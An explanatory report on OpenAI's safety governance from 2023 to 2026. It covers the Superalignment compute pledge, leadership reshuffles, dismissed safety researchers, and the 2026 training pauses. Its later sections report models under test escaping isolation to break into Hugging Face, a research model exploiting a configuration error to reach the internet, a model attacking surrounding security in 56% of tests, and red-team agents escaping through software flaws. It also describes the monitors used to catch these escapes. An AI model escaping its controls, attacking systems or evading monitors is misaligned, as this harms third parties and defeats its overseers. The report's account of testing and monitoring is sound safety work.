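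Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing power by July 2023, the team could have expected 200 units a year on the first reading, 50 a year on the second, and on the third perhaps 10 a year until 2026 and then 170 in the final year. The pledge covered only what OpenAI had already secured, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of its computing power as the company bought more chips.

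### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn it never received close to 20%, on any of these readings. They said its regular budget was far smaller and executives routinely refused its flex requests. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. But one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

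Kahn did not report what share the team actually received. His sources were anonymous because some feared for their jobs and others feared losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the equity of former employees who criticised the company. (Altman said that he had not known about this provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never used it.) The sources' accounts agreed on the main point, and Leike said publicly that his team had struggled for compute.

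It is harder to tell whether executives treated Superalignment worse than other teams. Computing power is scarce at every AI laboratory, so managers must refuse many requests for it. Kahn does not report how often OpenAI rejected flex requests from its other researchers. If it rejected most of them, its refusals of Superalignment's requests look like ordinary rationing, though they would still leave a public promise unmet.

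OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) then wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 to ask whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage it was dedicating. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. He added that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across OpenAI, not just one team's.

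The 2023 announcement gives Kwon some support. Leike and Sutskever dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called their team the company's "chief basic research bet" on it, and said they expected many teams to contribute. So OpenAI could have spent part of the 20% elsewhere without breaking its commitment. But Kwon's version of the commitment is broader than the announcement's. The announcement treated the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work, so OpenAI could not fairly count that towards the 20%. It also introduced the new team and the compute in the same sentence, so a researcher thinking of joining could naturally have assumed that most of the compute was for the team.

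On the evidence available, OpenAI did not give the Superalignment team the resources that its announcement had led people to expect. It may not have broken the literal promise, because the four years end in July 2027 and OpenAI could still claim to be on schedule if it planned to do most of the spending in the final year. Outsiders could check that claim only if OpenAI published how much it had spent and on which projects.

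### The loss of Sutskever

Sutskever left the board after the November 2023 crisis. He remained an employee for another six months but never came back to work. According to some reports, he led the team remotely during this period, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and played no part in directing it.

That left Leike to argue for the budget. The sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win such arguments. Five said the compute shortage got worse after the board crisis, which fits Leike's complaint that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

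Both accounts could be right if a bad situation became worse. The disagreement matters because the team had only about four months with Sutskever in good standing, enough for one or two quarterly budgets. If the team was already short of compute during those months, even a co-founder on the board could not secure what the company had publicly promised. If the serious trouble began later, the main cause may have been Sutskever's attempt to remove the chief executive.

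### May 2024

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. Leike resigned the same week and explained why in posts on X on 17 May. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that it was getting "harder and harder" to do his team's research. According to Palazzolo, he also complained that the team had too little say over the company's work, and said that these disagreements had reached a "breaking point". In thezvi's summary, Leike said that OpenAI was also neglecting the safety work needed for its next generation of models.

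Leike ended by asking the colleagues he was leaving to act with the "gravitas" appropriate to what they were building. He told them he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed, according to Goldman (2024). He soon joined Anthropic.

Altman thanked Leike and acknowledged that OpenAI had more safety work to do. On Saturday he and Brockman published a longer reply. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) presented it as an effort to reassure the public after the resignations. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had laid the foundations for safely deploying systems more capable than GPT-4. They said they did not yet know when future models would meet the company's safety bar for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Business Insider. OpenAI had not allowed such a delay for GPT-4o, which it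 had launched five days before the reply.

Altman and Brockman wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". They promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales", and wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Kahn took this as a shift from theoretical work on future models towards testing models under development. He may have overstated the difference, since Leike and Sutskever had also planned to experiment on existing models. In their reply, Altman and Brockman did not say how much computing power Leike and Sutskever's team had received.

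The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* raised another possible explanation, that OpenAI had overestimated the risk from AGI. The company's leaders may well have become less worried about superintelligence, and giving the team fewer chips would then make sense. But Altman and Brockman did not say so, and Kwon told the senators two months later that the 20% pledge still stood.

### Where the staff and the work went

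OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Publicly, it said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024).

The company also said this change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the team was already losing its separate identity before both leaders had gone, so their departures cannot fully explain the closure. Leike may have resigned partly because of the reorganisation, though his reported complaints were about resources and priorities.

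There is a reasonable case for spreading alignment researchers through a laboratory. They can work on the newest models and may influence how colleagues train them, which a separate team studying future systems could find difficult. But the people who had promised to solve alignment in four years had left, and a manager with other goals could more easily move the remaining researchers to other work. Many safety researchers did not stay under the new arrangement. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more who had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

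Later in May, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. The committee had 90 days to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards and then make recommendations to the full board, according to Fortune (2024). It oversaw the company's procedures and did not replace the Superalignment team's research. When OpenAI announced the committee, it also said it had begun training its next frontier model. Superalignment was the first of three safety groups that OpenAI broke up, by The Next Web's count.

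### What independence was worth

Superalignment had a famous leader and a widely reported promise of computing power, but the executives who ran the rest of OpenAI's research still decided how many chips it got. In that respect the team was no more independent than the GPT-4o testers. It may have been worse off, because Murati had less reason to care whether it succeeded. The success of a team inside her own organisation would have counted as hers, although she could have cut that team's budget without having to argue with a co-founder.

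The case cannot show which reporting line would have worked better, because the team's separation from product work, the vague pledge, the general shortage of chips and Sutskever's break with Altman all affected the team within the same few months. OpenAI also had no comparable team that kept its senior backer or had a guaranteed budget over the same period.

The 20% pledge gives some reason to doubt that a public promise can substitute for a budget. It set no quarterly minimum, made nobody responsible for measuring it, and gave the team no way to appeal when executives refused a request. A fixed quarterly allocation that only the board could reduce would have been much easier to enforce, though it might not have survived the change of directors after November 2023.

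## OpenAI after 2024: the CTO's job divided and safety placed under research

Since Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, no single executive has overseen research, product and safety together, as she did. Altman first took charge of the technical staff himself, then gave research to Mark Chen, products to Fidji Simo and later Greg Brockman, and the data centres to Uday Ruddarraju. Responsibility for safety took longest to settle; Altman oversaw the safety teams directly until March 2026, and by July they were part of Chen's organisation.

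### Research and products

OpenAI made Chen chief research officer in March 2025 and has kept him in the post through every later reshuffle. The job included some responsibility for safety, but Altman kept direct oversight of the safety teams for another year. Chen has long argued for keeping research close to the rest of the company. When OpenAI wound down several projects outside language models, he told the Financial Times that combining research with deployment "strengthens the company's science" by speeding up feedback, as Dataconomy reported. He later gave a similar reason for bringing safety into research.

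Responsibility for products shifted more often. OpenAI hired Kevin Weil as chief product officer in 2024, according to Fortune, so it had a senior product executive besides Murati during her last few months. By early 2026, Simo ran the products, including ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* describes her as Altman's number two. Some reports call her chief executive of applications, and others call her head of AGI deployment.

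Simo took medical leave in April 2026 after a relapse of a chronic condition, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Several executives divided her responsibilities, with Brockman taking over the products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported that Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to leading special projects for Altman in the same reshuffle. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also lost its product chief, the head of its Sora video app and its enterprise CTO on a single day that month.

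Simo gave up her job in July and became a part-time adviser. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Brockman would keep running the ChatGPT business and that OpenAI did not plan to replace Simo. CNBC called Brockman the company's "new second-in-command".

Brockman's responsibilities grew very quickly in 2026. In late March, The Information reported in its chart of OpenAI's leadership that he answered to Altman and spent most of his time writing code. By November he led the applied organisation, which turns research into products, and the head of computing infrastructure reported to him. OpenAI's new head of corporate affairs, Jill Hazelbaker, will also report to him when she starts in December, according to UA.News' *Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to join OpenAI*. Brockman once reported to Murati, and his job is now about as broad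 as hers was, but it does not include research or the safety teams.

In November 2026, OpenAI closed its separate robotics team. The researchers moved to Chen's organisation, and the people working on applied robotics and hardware moved to Brockman's, according to Ryan in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. The split shows how OpenAI now divides responsibility between Chen and Brockman. Before September 2024, both groups would probably have been under Murati.

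Dividing the CTO's job changes what happens when safety staff want to delay a product. Murati could hold back a ChatGPT release on her own authority. In November 2026 the head of safety would have to take a request for delay through research to Chen, who does not run ChatGPT. Chen would then have to persuade Brockman or go to Altman. A formal finding can still reach the chief executive through the Safety Advisory Group, but an informal request for more time, like the one the GPT-4o testers made to Murati, now has to go through more people.

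### A CTO for compute

Ruddarraju joined OpenAI from xAI in July 2025 and became chief technology officer for compute a year later. According to Business Today's *Who is Uday Ruddarraju?*, his post about the new job described work on the computing, networking, storage and machine learning systems that train frontier models, and on hardware manufacturing and data centre construction. These duties would not put him in charge of research, products or safety testing.

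Ruddarraju's title, CTO of compute, is easy to misread. Kulkarni (2026) gave it in full in *Uday Ruddarraju Appointed CTO, Compute At Microsoft-Backed OpenAI*, but a day later Kumar (2026) dropped "compute" from his headline, *OpenAl elevates Uday Ruddaraju to CTO*. India TV (2026) used both versions in one article, which could lead readers to think that Ruddarraju had inherited Murati's job.

Ruddarraju took over the whole infrastructure and compute organisation that autumn from Sachin Katti, whose last day was to be 15 November, and now reports to Brockman. According to Mint, Ruddarraju said he would have to spend more time on "the commercial side" because Katti had managed OpenAI's partnerships with suppliers.

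OpenAI has apparently had no company-wide CTO since Murati left. In March 2025 it did not plan to replace her, and each CTO title that has appeared since then covers only one part of the company, either enterprise or compute. The safety teams have therefore had to report to another executive.

### The safety teams before July 2026

OpenAI's safety leadership changed around the time Murati left. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024, and the company disbanded his team and moved its work to other departments. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, he cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left in November. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded her. His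 work covered alignment, rule-based rewards for training and tests for dangerous capabilities.

These teams probably reported to Altman, at least at first. Soon after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, the journalist Aaron Holmes had already written that the new structure appeared to consolidate more power directly under Altman.

The Preparedness team lost its second head in April 2025. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had taken over from Aleksander Mądry the previous July, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily work. Candela announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. He said years in management had disconnected him from hands-on technical work. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published the same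 day.

Besides changing the team's leader, OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams, including those that measured capabilities and those that built safeguards, the spokesperson said. The company had put "all governance" of safety under the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at OpenAI for five years. The spokesperson said that she decided which safeguards a model needed.

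Separating the testers from the people who judged their results made some sense, because a tester's manager could not settle a question about safeguards by controlling the tester's budget. But the advisory group could only recommend, and the new framework did not name its members. One anonymous former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI, "details about safety procedures were very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. This is one person's recollection, but it is easier to believe because Mądry and Candela both left the Preparedness job without a public announcement.

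Turnover also affected the board's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included Altman and several staff, among them Mądry, Weng and John Schulman. Altman had left the committee by September, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter would chair it. By April 2025, only two of the staff members, the head of security and the chief scientist, still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI. The committee had become more independent of the chief executive but had lost several people who knew the safety work in detail.

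OpenAI later restored the post of head of Preparedness. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill it.

At about the same time, OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a team it had created in September 2024 to promote its stated aim of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. The team's seven employees moved elsewhere and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. With seven people and a mandate to promote the company's mission, the team was a poor substitute for Superalignment, a research programme with a claim on a fifth of OpenAI's compute. The Next Web nonetheless called it Superalignment's successor, and Gizmodo made the same connection more cautiously. The closure is weaker evidence about OpenAI's technical safety work than that comparison suggests.

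In March 2026 Altman told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. He wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", according to The Information. He said in the same message that OpenAI had finished the initial development of its next major model.

Altman gave his own workload as the reason, which is plausible for a chief executive trying to finance so much construction. A direct line to him had some value for the safety teams, because they could take disagreements with research or product staff to somebody who managed both sides. It may not have helped them much, since he had pressed for the early release of o1 over the objections of Murati's teams.

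### Safety under the chief research officer

Zeff (2026) reported in WIRED on 10 July, in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, that OpenAI had reorganised to integrate its safety and research teams. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who moved from vice-president of research and head of alignment to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical commentary on the change by aidatumpoint, says that Glaese reports to Chen.

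In a memo to staff explaining the decision, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them much closer together, which made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. He wanted safety staff involved earlier, as part of frontier-model development.

Some invented numbers illustrate his argument. Suppose a laboratory releases a model every six months and its safety team needs four weeks to test the finished version. If the team finds a serious fault, the researchers have time to retrain the model before the next one is due. If the laboratory moves to a release every six weeks, testing takes up most of the interval, and any fault that requires retraining will either delay the launch or reach customers. The team can avoid this only by testing earlier versions during training, which requires daily contact with the researchers training the model.

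The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, which independently supports Chen's description of the pace. OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not "very fair" and that the company's practices remained rigorous, but did not give a different figure.

The new chain of command shows why critics worry about lost leverage. An objection to a model goes from Jain to Glaese and then to Chen, who is responsible both for producing the model and for the careers of the people who object. Even if nobody suppresses a warning, a tester may spend longer checking a worrying result than a reassuring one if she knows that a worrying result will delay her superior's main project.

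Glaese's background is a partial answer to the critics. She led alignment research before she managed the wider safety organisation, so OpenAI did not put it under a manager who knew only about making models more capable. But she still works for Chen, and a successor might have different experience.

Chen's reasons support involving safety staff early more than they support having them report to research. Safety staff could sit with the training team, attend its meetings and test its unfinished models while a manager outside research set their pay. Companies often separate daily work from line management in this way. The arrangement can be slow and confusing because each employee has two people to satisfy, and Chen may have thought OpenAI was moving too fast for it. He also treated the shorter release cycles as a fact that safety teams had to adapt to, even though he was one of the executives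 who could have lengthened them.

The arrangement probably affects objections to product launches differently from objections to training new models. Brockman runs ChatGPT, so Chen has less to lose than Murati did when a launch slips, and he might support a safety team that wanted more time. But an objection to training a new model is an objection to Chen's own work. Such objections became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a model used only by OpenAI's own researchers. The head of safety's new veto over large reinforcement learning runs partly makes up for her lack of independence in the reporting line.

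The table shows who was in charge of each area at four dates.

| Date | Company-wide CTO | Research | Products | Safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Murati | Murati, with Sutskever as chief scientist | Murati | Mostly Murati; Sutskever and Leike led Superalignment |
| Late 2024 | None | Altman, for the time being | Weil as chief product officer | Heidecke (safety systems) and Candela (Preparedness), probably under Altman |
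| March 2026 | None | Chen | Simo | Heidecke and Scandinaro; Altman gave up direct oversight this month |
| November 2026 | None | Chen | Brockman | Jain, under Glaese, under Chen |

The safety entry in the last row is based on reports from July to September, since the changes OpenAI made in October and November concerned robotics, computing and communications. Jain's status is slightly uncertain because OpenAI was looking for a permanent head of safety systems in July, but by mid-August a spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety".

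### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. It said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as part of a "streamlining" process, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

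An OpenAI spokesperson denied this and told The Next Web that the leads for the individual risks all reported to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to its article, which was based on the Financial Times report, and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

In both accounts, the work continues and OpenAI has divided responsibility for it by type of risk. The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. It also reported that Scandinaro, after about five months as head of Preparedness, was staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The spokesperson's statement did not mention him or a successor. If the team still exists, the leads seem to report directly to Jain rather than to a head of Preparedness.

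Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as a team. In April 2025 OpenAI said that several teams shared the preparedness work, and less than a year later it hired a new head of Preparedness. OpenAI could sincerely describe specialists who work in different groups but follow the same framework as a Preparedness team, while a journalist who learned that their shared manager had moved on would say the team was gone.

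The specialists' loss of a dedicated leader matters more than the name. A head of Preparedness could compare evidence across different kinds of danger, defend the testers' budget and argue that a model was too risky without having any other project to protect. Jain can do these things too, but she also has to run the rest of the company's safety systems. The Next Web complained that no single team now had a full view of the risks. This is partly right, although the Safety Advisory Group should still see the test results for every risk.

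It had also objected that decisions about critical risks would now rest with senior people inside the teams "shipping the product". That criticism looks weaker after OpenAI's reply. If the leads report to the head of safety, they are at least one step removed from the product managers, though still inside Chen's research organisation.

The Next Web also made a reasonable case for the change, which is that a central risk team can become the place "where warnings go to be filed rather than acted on". Cyber specialists who work beside the engineers building a model's safeguards may get a fault fixed sooner than specialists who send them a report. OpenAI slowed its next model in early August after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold, so the reorganisation had not stopped it from identifying the danger. That is only modest evidence for the new structure,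 because the old team may have started the assessment and OpenAI did not say who made the decision to slow the model.

### Departures and dismissals

In the same week that WIRED reported the merger, Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. Chen thanked him for his contributions. Heidecke's reasons are not public, but he might have disliked the reorganisation of his department, lost authority under it, or simply wanted to do something else after five years.

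Achiam resigned a few days earlier, according to Gizmodo. Axios reported that Agarwal also left in July, but gave no reason for either departure. Agarwal had become chair of the Safety Advisory Group in early 2025 for a term that should have lasted one year, so she may no longer have been running it when she left. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year.

OpenAI lost many other executives in these months. Twelve had left in 2026 by mid-August, including Lightcap and the chief revenue officer, according to a Business Insider count cited by The Next Web. An anonymous source told Axios that insiders saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders before a stock market listing, though the source seems to have been talking mainly about the commercial side. People were leaving every part of the company, so the safety resignations were not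 necessarily all protests, but the departures removed several of the people who knew how the safety process had developed.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He explained why he quit in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, writing that the company was sprinting from launch to launch and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

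Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He thought this was no longer acceptable for AI agents that could act on their own. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wanted laboratories to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with redundant systems to stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also said new regulation would not be enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done both in the weeks before his essay appeared.

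Robinson and Chen described similar time pressure. Chen saw shorter release cycles as a reason to bring safety staff closer to the people training the models. Robinson wanted more safety expertise and research before the company built more capable systems. His experience of 12 launches lends weight to his account of how rushed the work had become, but he objected to OpenAI's culture, so a different reporting line might not have satisfied him.

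OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the time Robinson's essay appeared. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company told the Wall Street Journal that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also said that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

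The researchers' account is very different. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. He believed the true reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

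It is unclear from the public evidence why OpenAI fired them. The three might well have broken a rule about confidential information while believing that they were following normal practice. OpenAI may also have had evidence that it could not publish without exposing that information. But it has asked outsiders to accept a serious accusation without saying what the three did, and Korbak's complaint that he never received a written explanation makes its position harder to defend.

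On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni went outside their reporting line and wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that safety staff need to work closely with outside experts and to have clear procedures for doing so. If the company could suddenly dismiss people for conduct it had treated as normal a month earlier, they wrote, the remaining employees would have to guess what was allowed.

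This would matter less if safety staff had an effective way to raise objections inside the company. Since July, all their managers have belonged to the research organisation, and Korbak says the head of safety told him he had been dismissed. An employee who thinks that research leaders are ignoring a danger may reasonably turn to the board or an outside evaluator.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Instead, the company made staff from METR and three other organisations "embedded assessors" in November. But critics told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the access fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed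 able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages.

One of the four, Apollo Research, published the limits on its contact with staff. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so for now that employee cannot count on raising a concern privately. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

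## OpenAI's training pauses and withheld release in 2026

From August 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models, restricted the release of one model and withheld another. This happened soon after the company moved its safety teams into research, so it offers some evidence of what the teams could achieve there. The decisions were also the first real test of the strictest rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

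### How the framework works

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, some agents that only employees use, and any older model whose conditions of use change significantly, for example because OpenAI publishes its weights. It deals only with "severe harm", by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

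Staff test a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it. Staff decide in advance which test scores count as signs of danger, but the group also considers how reliable the tests were before it concludes that a model has crossed a threshold. When the group judges the safeguards, it tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

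The advisory group has a lot of influence over the evidence but cannot stop a launch. It approves the accounts of how a model might cause harm, which are the basis for the thresholds, and it decides whether the framework covers a particular model when this is unclear. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's assessment of the model's capabilities, although OpenAI may withhold very sensitive details. A chief executive who ignored a finding that a model was dangerous would therefore have trouble hiding it from staff.

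This order of authority has changed little since the first version of December 2023. At that time, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appointed the group's members for a year at a time, much as OpenAI's leadership does now. The group was to report to management and the board at the same time, and the board could already reverse a decision. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, welcomed the board's power because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive.

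OpenAI made bigger changes to its list of dangers in 2025. It dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, made AI self-improvement a category of its own, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. It also removed persuasion from the framework, including the limit that one researcher thought GPT-4o might have exceeded. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules on political use and investigations of misuse.

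The Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems and the head of Preparedness can also propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties. It is unclear whether anyone has been head of Preparedness since the summer. The legal department manages updates to the framework, and major ones go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

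In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that the advisory group "may" review the company's decisions to move a model from one stage to the next. That leaves open whether the group has to see every such decision.

### August: the partial halt on Astra

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only the High level.

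The next day, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It stopped any internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

The concern came from OpenAI's own tests and from expert assessments over the preceding few days. OpenAI did not say who made the decision, how much work had stopped, or for how long. Its announcement does not mention the advisory group.

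No outside incident directly forced this halt, since Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI was already dealing with the consequences of that attack, and this probably affected how strict the new controls were. The company also tended to be cautious about uncertain results. In its May 2026 governance framework, it said it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

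### The two-week pause in reinforcement learning

The July attack hit Hugging Face and four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) did not name. On 18 August OpenAI announced that, after the attack, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave no start date, so the pause may have begun before the halt on Astra.

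The attack was clearly the main cause. OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then checked each type of work before letting it resume. Until July, OpenAI had mainly monitored the uses it considered most dangerous, not every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, use tools in reinforcement learning or testing.

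OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires additional computing power equal to about 20% of what it uses to run the monitored models. It said the wider security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run and many smaller jobs on hold after the two weeks ended. Fortune reported that work on customer products continued. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment projects as it moved work into the more secure environments. These projects were in a better position than the Superalignment researchers had been when they asked for extra chips.

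The company again did not name anyone who had proposed or approved the pause. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, was responsible for the delayed research, so he must at least have had to carry out the pause. Critics of the July reorganisation had worried that a research chief would protect his own projects from the safety teams. In this case the research organisation bore most of the disruption, though any executive would have found it hard to carry on as before after such a serious breach.

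In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way on 18 August, eleven days after the company said that Astra might already have reached that level.

### September: a Critical model with restricted access

OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient for release.

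The framework barred OpenAI from developing a Critical model further until it had specified safeguards of a Critical standard, but the company restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it had spent the weeks since 7 August building the required protections. But the 2025 framework did not define the Critical standard, so the company was working out what would be adequate while deciding whether its own model had met it, and staff who thought the safeguards too weak had no fixed requirement to cite.

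OpenAI published some of its evidence. In tests of attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added separate filters and monitoring to catch requests that Astra failed to refuse. The company also gave both models a difficult task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests run without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did.

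These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and it modelled the temptation test on the attack it had just suffered. Astra's good behaviour on that test is weaker evidence that it would avoid failures nobody had thought to imitate.

OpenAI planned to release Astra generally with tight limits on cyber work. A small group of testers would get its advanced cyber capabilities first, and the company would then admit more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to prepare these arrangements. The safeguards could also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to say when the general version would arrive.

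The announcement omits what the advisory group recommended and who in management approved the release. If safety staff pressed for the restrictions, they won a meaningful concession, but the product still reached customers. Product executives are more likely to accept limits on a launch than to give it up, because they can still sell a limited product.

### The pause of 20 September

The next pause began about three weeks later. During training, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI contained the incident and suspended training of its most capable models.

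OpenAI found this failure itself, which is an improvement on July. The company also replayed its records of the Hugging Face attack through the new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what the models had done, so this was an easier test than catching a new kind of escape.

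During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by setting teams of AI agents to escape from the research environment. Some reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

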